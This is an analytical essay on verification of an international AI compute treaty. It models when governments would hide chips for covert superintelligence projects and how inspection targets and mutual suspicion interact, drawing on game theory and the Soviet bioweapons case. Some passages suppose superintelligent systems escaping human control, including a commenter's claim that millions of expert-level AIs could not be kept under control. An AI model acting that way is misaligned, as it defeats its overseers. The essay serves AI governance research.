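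A covert project could still yield something short of superintelligence, such as better cyberweapons or a military AI somewhat ahead of everyone else's. If an undetected failure is worth S, the expected gain becomes

(1 − d)(pB + (1 − p)S) − dL − K

With the figures in the worked example, the sceptical government cheats once S exceeds about 14, even though it gives superintelligence only a 1 percent chance. Planners who looked only at beliefs about superintelligence would expect this government to comply.

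A fragile treaty provides another reason to hide chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the scenario's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. A government that accepted that figure might want a reserve of chips and trained staff in case the race resumed, even if it did not believe that a few thousand chips would ever be enough. Suppose the reserve would be useful in 48 percent of cases and the penalty, cost and chance of detection are as before. Hiding it is then worthwhile if the resulting head start is worth more than about 31, which is less than a third of the value of superintelligence in the example.

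These motives limit the argument. Beliefs about the compute requirement show which governments might try to win outright with a small project. But a government that wants a head start or a better weapon will choose the size of its hidden cluster for other reasons, so a detection target based on the believed requirement may be too high or too low to catch it.

### Four combinations of belief and truth

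Once a government has chosen whether to cheat, the outcome depends on how much compute superintelligence actually requires. The government can be bullish, expecting superintelligence to need little compute, or bearish, expecting it to need a great deal, and the true requirement can be low or high.

| | The true requirement is low | The true requirement is high |
|---|---|---|
| **The government is bullish** | It has a motive to cheat, and a small covert project could succeed | It has a motive to cheat, but a small covert project would fail |
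| **The government is bearish** | It has no motive to cheat on a small scale, but someone could cross the line by accident | It has no motive to cheat on a small scale, and a small project would be harmless |

A government that is bullish and right poses the familiar arms control problem. The planner and the violator agree about what the hidden chips can do, and inspectors have to find the chips in time. A government that is bearish and right causes no trouble, at least with respect to superintelligence.

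A government that cheats because it overestimates its chances of success still damages the treaty. It diverts chips, deceives inspectors and assembles researchers who have something to hide. If another country discovers the project, it will have no good way of knowing that the project was hopeless, and the treaty may collapse. The project could also become feasible over time. Suppose it has a hundredth of the compute it needs. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the same cluster will have enough in a little over four years, or in two years if the requirement falls tenfold a year. The treaty's research restrictions are meant to stop that decline, but a covert laboratory would ignore them.

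The argument from beliefs fails when a government overestimates how much compute superintelligence needs. Suppose every government is sure that it needs 10^28 FLOP, and inspectors look only for projects large enough to perform that much in a year, which would take about 317,000 chips. A defence ministry with no plans to build superintelligence keeps an undeclared cluster of 5,000 chips for work on cyberweapons, which is too small for inspectors to look for. The cluster can perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the true requirement is 10^25, the ministry has sixteen times the compute needed to build superintelligence.

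A permitted run in a declared facility could cross the line by accident in the same way. The formula doesn't cover these cases because it describes a deliberate choice to pursue superintelligence.

Planners cannot tell which column of the table they are in, so a sensible detection target has to work in either one. They may be able to learn something about the rows, because governments leave evidence of what they expect.

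### Combining the two standards

The target, T, is measured by the total FLOP that a covert project could perform. Inspectors can find projects at or above T but will miss many below it. To cover all four cases, T must therefore be low enough that nobody capable of running a covert project would find one below T tempting, and that no project below T has a serious chance of producing superintelligence.

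Let V be the smallest amount of compute with which the most bullish capable violator would think it worth cheating. The first condition then requires T to be no higher than V. Let C be the planner's cautious estimate, the amount below which the planner is willing to bet that nobody could build superintelligence. The second condition requires T to be no higher than C. The highest target that meets both conditions is the lower of the two:

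T = min(V, C)

A still lower target would make inspections harder without adding anything that the two conditions ask for.

Neither V nor C is anyone's best guess. Suppose a planner's median estimate of the requirement is 10^28 FLOP, with normally distributed uncertainty in orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders. If the planner accepts at most a 5 percent chance that a missed project could succeed, C is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1/300 of the median.

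Now suppose a government has the same opinion as the planner, and compute is the only obstacle to its project. With the figures in the worked example, it cheats once it believes its chance of success exceeds 15 percent, at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The planner's cautious standard gives a lower number, so it sets the target. If the government's median is 10^26 instead, V falls to about 3 × 10^24 and the government's belief sets the target. The two standards give the same target when the government's median is about one-eighth of the planner's, so a government that is only slightly more optimistic than the planner doesn't change the target.

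If a government shares the planner's median of 10^28 FLOP but values the prize at 1,000, cheating becomes worthwhile once it believes it has a 1.5 percent chance of success. That puts V at roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about fifty times lower than with a prize of 100. V falls because the larger prize makes the government willing to act on outcomes it considers very unlikely, even though its beliefs about compute haven't changed. A planner who asked the government only for its best estimate of the compute required would miss this effect.

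Under the combined rule, the argument from beliefs matters less when planners are already cautious about small training runs. MIRI regards even 10^24 FLOP as a gamble, and if its caution set the detection target as well as the training cap, few governments would be optimistic enough to lower the target further. The argument matters more for planners who are confident that small projects would fail, such as those who calculate that China's hidden chips would need more than a decade. Even if that calculation is good, it gives only C, and the planners would still have to find out whether the Chinese government agreed with it.

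Both numbers would need regular review, since a discovery could suddenly lower either one. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* lets the head of its technical secretariat immediately change the training limits, or the size at which owners must declare a cluster, in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. Negotiators could write a similar procedure for the detection target. But inspectors could hardly learn to find projects a tenth of the size within a month, so they would need some spare capability from the start.

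### Whether states calculate like this

One objection is that governments don't decide by multiplying probabilities. A ministry may hide chips to protect its budget, or a leader may want a secret programme for prestige. A project that existed before the treaty may continue because nobody wants to be the one to close it. Some governments may also keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed. They don't defend this assumption because the argument for racing that they criticise already relies on it. They add that a state unaware of what superintelligence could do would have no particular motive to race.

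The argument doesn't need the arithmetic, only a tendency for governments to cheat more readily when they think a small project would work. A minister who dismisses a proposal because "you could never do it with so few chips" is comparing the odds with the costs without putting a number on either. Friedman's criticism of AI 2040 also assumes that incentives matter. He argues that AI 2040 confuses a shared interest with a bargain that each side has reason to keep. The United States and China might both fear uncontrolled AI, and each might still do better by cheating than by complying.

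Dropping the exact calculation weakens the conclusion that one actor sets the standard. If belief only makes cheating more likely, less optimistic governments may also cheat, and their combined risk can be large. Suppose the most optimistic government has a 20 percent chance of starting a covert project and ten others have a 3 percent chance each. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of the ten cheats is about 26 percent. A treaty designed entirely around the most optimistic government could fail to reduce the larger part of the risk, especially if the others would hide their chips in different ways.

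Beliefs can also follow from decisions. A leader who wants a secret programme for other reasons will probably find scientists willing to promise that it will work, and the official estimate of p will rise accordingly. Outsiders who obtained that estimate would be reading a justification for the programme. Evidence that small projects fail would do little to change the leader's mind. The planner's cautious estimate is more useful against such a government, because C does not depend on why anyone cheats.

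## Why the other parties' confidence depends on expectations too

A government that would never cheat first can still cause a compute treaty to collapse. If it thinks a rival could build superintelligence with chips that inspectors would miss, it may withdraw or start a secret project rather than be the only country that kept its word. Scher and colleagues think leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They would have only their expectations to go on, as a potential violator would.

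### An assurance game

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or trust dilemma. Each player does best if both cooperate, but a player who expects the other to defect would rather defect too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because racing is so dangerous that a state confident that its rival would hold back would have no reason to race.

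The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first. Racing means running a project, secret or open, that would succeed. A hidden project that would fail counts as compliance here because it doesn't harm the other side.

| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Let r be A's estimate of the chance that B is racing. Complying is worth 10(1 − r) to A, and racing is worth 8(1 − r) + 4r. The two are equal when r is one-third. Below that A complies, and above it A races, even though it would prefer that neither government did. B faces the same payoffs, so the treaty holds only while each government puts the chance that the other is racing below one-third.

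The threshold is x/(x + y), where x is what a state loses by racing against an honest rival (10 − 8 = 2) and y is what it loses by complying while the rival races (4 − 0 = 4).

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work, because states would so strongly prefer mutual restraint to a race. This follows only if the preference comes from the danger of racing itself. Suppose mutual compliance were worth 100 and racing alone 98. The gap between mutual restraint and a two-sided race would grow from 6 to 96, but a state that raced by mistake would still lose only 2, and the threshold would stay at a third. If mutual compliance instead kept its value in the table, and fear of losing control cut the value of racing alone to 4 and of a two-sided race to 1, the threshold would rise to 86 percent. But a government that expected to be at the winner's mercy might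 value being left behind at −34 instead of 0, which would lower its threshold to 5 percent if the other payoffs stayed as in the table.

In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, accepting a danger to all of humanity. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

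### What a clean inspection report is worth

A's estimate, r, is the product of h, the chance A assigns to B hiding a project, and w, the chance A assigns to such a project working. A's value for w depends on how much compute A believes the project would need.

Inspections can lower h. Suppose A initially thinks there is an even chance that B is hiding 1,000 chips, and inspectors then search and find nothing. The more likely the inspectors were to find a project of that size, the more this reassures A.

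| Chance that inspectors would find the project | A's suspicion after they find nothing (h) | r if A thinks the project would probably work (w = 80%) | r if A doubts it (w = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 27% | 3% |
| 90% | 9% | 7% | 1% |

With a threshold of a third, a sceptical government stays in the treaty even if inspectors could never find 1,000 chips. A bullish government would leave in that case, but would stay if the chance of detection were 29 percent. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that imperfect verification can be enough. But if the threshold is 5 percent, the bullish government needs a detection chance of about 93 percent to stay.

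The top row matters most for choosing a detection target. When a project is too small for inspectors to find, their failure to find it leaves A as suspicious as before.

### The most worried verifier

The most worried verifier is the party most likely to abandon the treaty for fear that another party, such as the most bullish violator, might cheat. It may be worried because it thinks cheating would take little compute, because it distrusts its rival, or because it has more to lose by falling behind. A government with average views on compute could therefore be the most worried if it has a long history of being deceived.

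Suppose government A thinks 1,000 chips running for a year would be enough to build superintelligence, and government B thinks it would take 100,000. Assume for simplicity that each government is tempted to run any project it thinks is large enough, and fears others running one.

| Where inspectors search | Smallest project the host might try | Smallest project the other side fears |
|---|---|---|
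| In A | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| In B | 100,000 chips | 1,000 chips |

If the treaty applies one detection target everywhere, deterring the most optimistic potential violator and reassuring the most worried verifier both require a target of 1,000 chips, because A is both. The two requirements differ if A is unable to cheat, perhaps because its press and courts would expose any secret programme. Nobody capable of cheating is then tempted by fewer than 100,000 chips, so a target based on the potential violator would be 100,000, but A would still want inspectors to be able to find 1,000 chips in B.

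A's fear can be reasonable even though B sees no point in such a small project, because A may not know what B thinks, and one discovery could change B's mind. B might also hide 1,000 chips for cyberweapons and then find a better use for them. Convincing A that B is sceptical would lower h and cost much less than searching for such small clusters, but a government that was cheating would also say it was sceptical.

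In the opposite case, A is sceptical and B, which can hide chips, is bullish. B's temptation sets the target at 1,000 chips, but A doesn't fear such a project because it thinks the project would fail. That might change if A discovered a hidden site. If B's scientists were willing to risk the treaty for 1,000 chips, A could reasonably wonder whether they knew something it didn't, and its estimate of w would rise.

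The rule for the detection target therefore needs a third term. Let W be the smallest hidden project that would push the most worried party over its threshold if inspectors could not find projects of that size. With V for the most bullish violator's temptation and C for the planner's caution, as before, the target becomes

T = min(V, C, W)

There are other ways to deal with W besides lowering the target. A party may stay in the treaty because it has learned to trust its rival, or because other countries have promised to defend it.

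Inspectors' methods must also be known to deter violators, but they can reassure a government while staying secret. A secret method of finding chips, for example, can reassure the government that has it. The MIRI draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence, which could therefore reassure Washington and Beijing. A smaller member without spy satellites would have to trust what they or the Technical Body reported.

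### Fearing the other side's fear

A treaty can also fail when neither government wants to cheat and neither thinks a small project would work. Suppose A is sure that B would never cheat first, but sees a 40 percent chance that B suspects A and will race for that reason. B could race openly by leaving the treaty and using every chip it had declared, and A might give such a project a 90 percent chance of success. A's estimate of r is then 36 percent, just over the threshold, so A races and confirms any suspicion B had.

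Higher-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what others believe, make the whole declared stock of chips relevant, and a detection target does not cover that stock. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country withdraws and races, others may follow. Their draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. It leaves out stronger options they mention, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. Such measures make it less urgent to leave first, but they do not affect undeclared chips.

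Joint inspections have an advantage over spying because both governments receive the same report, so each knows what the other has seen. If A's intelligence service secretly establishes that B is honest, A feels safer, but B does not know that A feels safer and may still expect A to race.

Evidence that B is rational reassures A only if A also knows roughly what B believes. A rational government has a reason to cheat if its scientists are sufficiently optimistic and it has little fear of losing control. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could trust each other simply by showing that they are reliably rational, since neither would then have a reason to cheat, but this reasoning doesn't hold for such a government.

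### What the drafts and studies do about suspicion

Scher and colleagues treat mutual suspicion as a reason to track down chips that already exist. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so the search matters even if it is laborious and new production soon dwarfs the existing stock. By that measure, locating 98.5 percent of chips, as the planners in *Introducing Plan A* expect to do, may not be enough. If a country had two million H100-equivalents, roughly what Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for China in 2025, the other 1.5 percent would be 30,000, which could perform nearly 10^27 FLOP in a year. A government that thinks 1,000 chips are enough for one project would conclude that the unlocated chips could supply thirty.

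Asking owners to volunteer their chips would be easier politically, but Scher and colleagues doubt that it would give enough assurance, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was holding some back. They warn that suspicion alone could cause the framework to collapse. They propose that each country's intelligence agencies gather information about the other's clusters before the treaty begins. Inspectors would then compare declarations with several years of sales records, because even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels. This check would work less well for smuggled chips, whose buyers tried to make them hard to trace.

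Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also expect states to refuse limits if they can't trust others to accept the same ones. They distinguish checking what declared data centres are doing from establishing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. They think whistleblowers could help with both, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. A small project needs fewer accomplices, so whistleblowers least reassure a government that fears small projects. The paper covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so a party afraid of a few hundred chips would need verification beyond what it describes.

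The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, comes closer to planning for a worried party. It assumes that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may drastically increase what a given quantity of compute can do. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that verification might have to cover even that work. A scheme that worked under these conditions should satisfy a government that expected them. But the report does not specify how fast algorithms might improve, so its pessimistic assumptions do not yield a number of chips.

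The report acknowledges that a state can easily show inspectors a data centre but will struggle to prove that it has no others. Counting chips helps, because the more of a country's chips inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for a secret project. The report then considers a perfect system covering 80 percent of a state's hardware, and says that how concerned the other side should be about the rest depends on the political reasons for the agreement. In the terms used here, it depends on r. The same 20 percent could be harmless to a government that thinks superintelligence needs every chip in the country and intolerable to one that thinks it needs a thousand.

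Inspections can create new fears, because inspectors looking for hidden chips may also learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be mild for superintelligence, because a project would be large enough to tell apart easily from civilian work. They concede in a footnote that this could change if training becomes easier to distribute or if algorithms reduce the scale of training. The most worried verifier is likely to believe one of these changes has already happened.

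### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best-known arms control treaty without verification, and it has a record of massive cheating. The Oxford report says that great powers accepted the lack of verification partly because they thought covert violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. President Nixon reportedly said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." In the payoff table, this means a party loses little by complying while a rival cheats. If that outcome were worth 3 instead of 0, the threshold would rise from a third to two-thirds.

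The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 written testimony to the US Congress, says that the Soviet Central Committee approved a huge expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme violated the convention from its entry into force in 1975. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, including plants that could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

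One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that an offensive biological programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Given the timing, the messages could have influenced the Soviet decision to expand.

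Historians disagree about whether the American deception encouraged the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Leitenberg's work supports both views. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the 2012 history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas. According to that summary, the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped its own programme, and this belief gave the Soviet programme impetus. In testimony two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior scientists from the programme. He also noted that there is no mention of the American messages in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992.

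The two accounts are compatible if Soviet officials already distrusted the United States and the double agent made little difference. Leitenberg judged the deception and left open how much the wider suspicion mattered. The lack of any mention in the papers is weak evidence about 1971, since the earliest dates from fifteen years later.

Other facts suggest that suspicion was at most a secondary cause. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when by Leitenberg's account no other country had one. A small group of senior scientists, military officers and officials of the Military Industrial Commission kept it going, and they had careers to protect. Soviet intelligence never located an American programme between 1971 and 1992, but the work continued. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

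The Soviet case offers some evidence that suspicion can outlast a rival's real disarmament when no inspector can confirm it, and that officials can use such suspicion to justify what they already want to do. It does not establish that belief drove the violation. The Soviet Union had a programme long before it had anything to fear from an American one, so it was not the reluctant cheater of the assurance game. Inspections in the United States might have removed an excuse without changing the Soviet decision.

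The American and British response is more informative about the game. Their intelligence on the programme had been poor for two decades, until the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. By July 1991, the two governments had pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it and denied that it existed. A Soviet deputy foreign minister told Ken Alibek, the scientist who brought him the official denial, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to a book presentation from CISSM (2013), Leitenberg's research centre at the University of Maryland.

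Both Western governments now had strong evidence that their rival was cheating on a vast scale, yet they stayed in the convention and did not restart their own programmes. The threshold explains why they could tolerate the cheating. Soviet biological weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter their use. They waited until 1992 for Boris Yeltsin to admit that the programme existed. A government that found a hidden superintelligence project, and thought the project might soon undermine its nuclear deterrent, would be unlikely to wait so long.

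## Whose beliefs count and how to estimate them

Many people think superintelligence would take very little compute, but most of them are no threat to a treaty. A blogger who is sure that one graphics card would be enough, for example, has no laboratory and no spies to protect it. Such a belief matters only if the person or group holding it also has chips, skilled people, a way to keep the project secret and a motive to run it.

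### Who could run a covert project

| | Chips | Skilled people | Secrecy | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Enough for almost any believed requirement | Thousands at home | Strong, with military sites and intelligence services | Rivalry with each other, but a lot to lose if the treaty ends |
| Smaller states | Hundreds or thousands, bought or smuggled | Few, so they would have to recruit abroad | Good at home, but weak against foreign pressure | Security or prestige, at the risk of severe punishment |
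| Companies | Many, but nearly all on record | The best in the world | Weak, since staff can talk and the home government is watching | Profit, though they could hardly sell the result openly |
| Criminal and extremist groups | Few | Very few | Practised at hiding, but without territory of their own | Possibly strong, and hard to deter by punishment |

Planners usually worry about the United States and China. IFP, an American think tank, puts roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute in the United States, with China and everyone else sharing the rest. *Introducing Plan A* treats other countries' participation as a nice gesture, on the grounds that none of them could do much with AI. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter could not see who besides the United States and China might hide 100,000 chips.

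These judgements depend on the requirement being large. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $30 million, which almost any government could afford. The more optimistic an actor is, the fewer resources it needs to count as a potential violator. If actors everywhere came to believe that less was required, planners would have to consider some that they had safely ignored.

Skilled people are harder to obtain. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and a member of its team guesses that without the 500 most important researchers, frontier algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the present rate. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of those 500, but they are experts in today's methods, and a government that expected superintelligence from a brain-like design would recruit others. The early work might not need many chips either. MIRI cites research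 in which about two-thirds of recent innovations took less computing power than 16 H100s, the level at which monitoring starts in its draft.

One reader asked MIRI how a treaty would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which has money, an interest in unusual weapons and plenty of practice at smuggling. MIRI answered that governments would crack down on chip smuggling, that few people have the know-how, and that most of those who do would be under strong social pressure not to defect. This is persuasive as long as a project needs both thousands of chips and rare expertise. If a cartel obtained both, the threat of sanctions would hardly deter it, and the authorities would have to find and seize the chips.

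Companies matter mainly through their governments. A company violating the treaty alone has to deceive its own government as well as foreign inspectors, and a company that its government protects is part of a state project.

Even the major powers may contain several actors. Another commenter objected that AI 2040 carefully separates the president, Congress and the laboratories on the American side but treats China as a single body, although a deal that enriched ordinary Chinese citizens might weaken the leaders who had to sign it. Such divisions also matter for cheating, because an army or a ministry with its own chips and scientists could start a project that the head of government would have refused. The small group behind the Soviet biological weapons programme might have done so if the leadership in Moscow had lost interest.

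### Why more actors make the extreme matter more

In some situations, any one member of a group can act for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so the planet cools. If every member acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the group and harmful actions happen too often, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

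In their model, each agent's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One agent has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. If p is that chance, the chance that at least one of N independent agents makes the mistake is

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is about 50 percent for four agents and 82 percent for ten.

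Starting a covert project is an action of this kind. Suppose capable actors' estimates of the compute required are normally distributed on a log scale around 10^28 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and each actor forms its estimate independently.

| Number of capable actors | Expected lowest belief (FLOP) | Distance below the average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^28 | None |
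| 2 | 10^27.2 | 7-fold |
| 5 | 10^26.3 | 55-fold |
| 10 | 10^25.7 | 200-fold |
| 100 | 10^24.2 | Nearly 6,000-fold |

The average belief is the same in every row. A planner who counts only the US and Chinese governments would expect the more optimistic of the two to be within a factor of ten of that average. If ten smaller states or government agencies also pass the four tests, the planner has to prepare for a far more optimistic potential violator.

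Governments' beliefs are probably not independent, because governments read the same papers and hire from the same companies. If three-quarters of the variance in their beliefs came from shared influences, the lowest of ten beliefs would be around 10^26.8 FLOP on average, and the lowest of a hundred around 10^26.1. Shared influences bring the highest and lowest beliefs closer together, but they could also make every government wrong in the same direction.

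The most extreme believer is probably mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues compare the unilateralist's curse to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that every other bidder thought the item was worth less. If beliefs in the example are centred on the truth, the most optimistic of ten governments is attempting the job with about a two-hundredth of the compute required.

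A perfectly rational government would allow for this. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the value of an action is as uncertain as each agent's estimate of it, an agent in a group of four should act only when its estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the error, while an agent on its own can act on any positive estimate. A government that reasoned this way might notice that every other state thought its idea needed more compute, and drop it.

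There are several reasons not to rely on such modesty. To correct its estimate, a government needs some idea of what the others think, which is hard to get when everyone's best estimates are secret. A government with its own research programme will tend to attribute the disagreement to its better data, and occasionally it will be right. Governments' beliefs may also not be centred on the truth. If most are too pessimistic, the outlier could be the only one with a realistic figure. Even a government whose estimate is wrong can wreck the treaty by hiding chips.

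The remedies in the paper don't transfer well either. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their information, hold a vote or defer to existing institutions, and summarise the last two as "comply in action, defy in thought." A treaty would also require an optimistic government to comply while disagreeing. But their agents all want what is best for everyone and disagree only about what that is, whereas a violator wants an advantage for itself. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, history offers no clear support for suppressing unilateral action. Planners don't have to settle that dispute, since they need only the statistics of extreme estimates.

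The same statistics apply to the most worried verifier. Bostrom and colleagues extend their model to cases where any one member can spoil a joint undertaking, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. If any one major party's withdrawal would end a compute treaty, each additional major party makes it more likely that one of them will be worried enough to leave.

### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

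Asking whether a government "believes in superintelligence" combines four separate questions: how much compute it thinks building superintelligence would take, how long it thinks that would take, whether it thinks anyone could control the system, and how valuable it thinks the system would be. A government can be optimistic about one of these and sceptical about the rest.

Beliefs about time are the easiest to find, because politicians and company heads like to give dates. A date alone reveals little about compute. An official who expects superintelligence in three years may be counting on data centres ten times the size of today's, in which case a few thousand hidden chips will look useless. But once the hidden stock is fixed, a belief about time becomes a belief about compute. One H100-equivalent performs about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so

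believed requirement = hidden chips × expected years × 3.2 × 10^22

If a government has hidden 10,000 chips and expects them to succeed in two years, it must think about 6 × 10^26 FLOP is enough. If it expects to need ten years, it must think the figure is about 3 × 10^27.

This calculation assumes that methods don't improve. If the government instead expects its methods to become three times as efficient each year, two years of work corresponds to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and ten years to nearly 2 × 10^31. A government that expects success in ten years could therefore believe almost anything about how much compute today's methods would need, while one that expects success in two years could believe only a fairly narrow range of estimates.

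A government's fear of losing control of the AI can outweigh beliefs that would otherwise lead it to cheat. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who expect states to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. It accepts that some state might be reckless enough to take that risk, but a leader who expected certain death would not cheat. A 5 percent chance of losing control would deter the bullish government in the earlier worked example only if it counted the disaster as nine times the size of the prize.

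Participants in the AI 2040 discussion disagreed about whether fear would be enough to prevent cheating. One thought neither the United States nor China would attempt a covert project in a world alarmed enough to sign such a deal. Another replied that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, and each would still gain by secretly going a little beyond it. That reply works if danger increases gradually with capability, but it fails if leaders think the first superintelligence would kill them, since they would then have no use for the advantage.

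How much a government values coming first in AI depends on what it thinks rivals could do about it. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes a 2017 Chinese plan that sought a "first mover advantage" in AI, which CSET takes to imply an ever-widening lead as AI produces better versions of itself. A government that expects such a lead will value coming first very highly. One that expects to copy any breakthrough within months will value it less, and will also worry less about a rival's breakthrough. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. That belief would affect China's fear of being left behind, and so its assurance, more than its view of whether a small project of its own would work.

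### The dispute over AI 2040's covert project

AI 2040 provides a rare example of people expecting very different results from the same hidden chips. In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents before the deal takes full effect in 2030. Without a deal, an open race would have produced superintelligence in about 2031. A reader worked out that the covert project was expected to succeed only around 2044 and asked why it would need more than ten years to do one year of work.

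The reader argued that the covert project would see almost every new algorithm, because the deal requires companies to publish their research. The reader also argued that AI at the level of top human experts would be in everyday use by then, so the project would only have to make the remaining progress.

One of the scenario's developers replied that compute drives progress and the covert project would have very little of it. The world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, with roughly half of them working on AI research, 200 times as many as the project had. The deal also favours progress through more compute over better algorithms, partly to limit what a covert project could learn. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, another defender of the plan says that monitoring would make it very hard to use the legal expert-level AIs for secret research. He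 estimates that the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal, and around a 10 percent chance of reaching expert level undetected before 2040.

Most of the disagreement seems to be about how much a shortage of compute slows research. The forecasters estimate that a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, which implies that a thirtyfold cut slows it about 14-fold. The last year before superintelligence would then take about 14 years, which matches the 2044 date. At the ends of their 80 percent interval, it would take 6 or 22 years. The reader gave no figure, but someone who thought that each tenfold cut only doubled the time would expect the project to finish in under three years.

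Such a difference could decide whether a government cheats. If foreign intelligence has a 20 percent chance of finding the project each year, the chance of discovery is 49 percent over three years and 96 percent over 14. With the prize, penalty and cost from the earlier example, a government that expects to need three years would cheat if it thought its chance of success was at least 52 percent. A government that expects to need 14 years would comply even if it were certain that the project would eventually work and the prize were ten times as large.

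The two expectations differ little in compute. Half a million chips perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in three years and 2 × 10^29 in 14, less than a fivefold difference. Published estimates of the compute required differ by far more. Chip failure is also less of a problem for the shorter project. One commenter understood that most AI chips break after about five years of use, though MIRI knows of no good estimates of how long they last.

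According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, believes that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones. But the transparent projects are supposed to pause at the level of top experts in the mid-2030s. A covert project less than 14 times slower could catch up by continuing to work during the pause.

Another commenter expected superintelligence within a few years of the deal because he thought humans could not keep control of millions of expert-level AIs, however closely inspectors watched the data centres. His early date is therefore not evidence of what hidden chips could do.

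### Signs of what a government expects

No government will publish the smallest project it would consider worth the risk, so outsiders have to infer it from intelligence, spending, official statements and the advice leaders receive, all of which can mislead.

Spending shows that a government cares about AI, but a huge data centre programme suggests that it thinks AI needs a great deal of compute, or that it wants to run AI for millions of users. Generous support for small teams working on methods that need few chips would be more worrying, though also ambiguous. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency because export controls and a lack of capital leave them short of compute. They would have to economise whatever they believed about superintelligence. Years of improving efficiency could still persuade their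 engineers, and then officials, that superintelligence needs less compute than the Americans think.

Governments tailor their official statements to their audience. A sceptical government might exaggerate its prospects to get better terms in a negotiation, while an optimistic one planning to cheat would pretend to be sceptical. A history of bluffing also makes sincere statements hard to recognise. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence, so the United States might dismiss a serious one.

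Expert advice is closer to what leaders hear, but companies have their own reasons for giving it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek then became the first laboratory outside the United States to reproduce OpenAI's advance in reasoning models, which put that assessment in doubt. Advisers also disagree, and an outsider may know what each one thinks but not whom the leader trusts.

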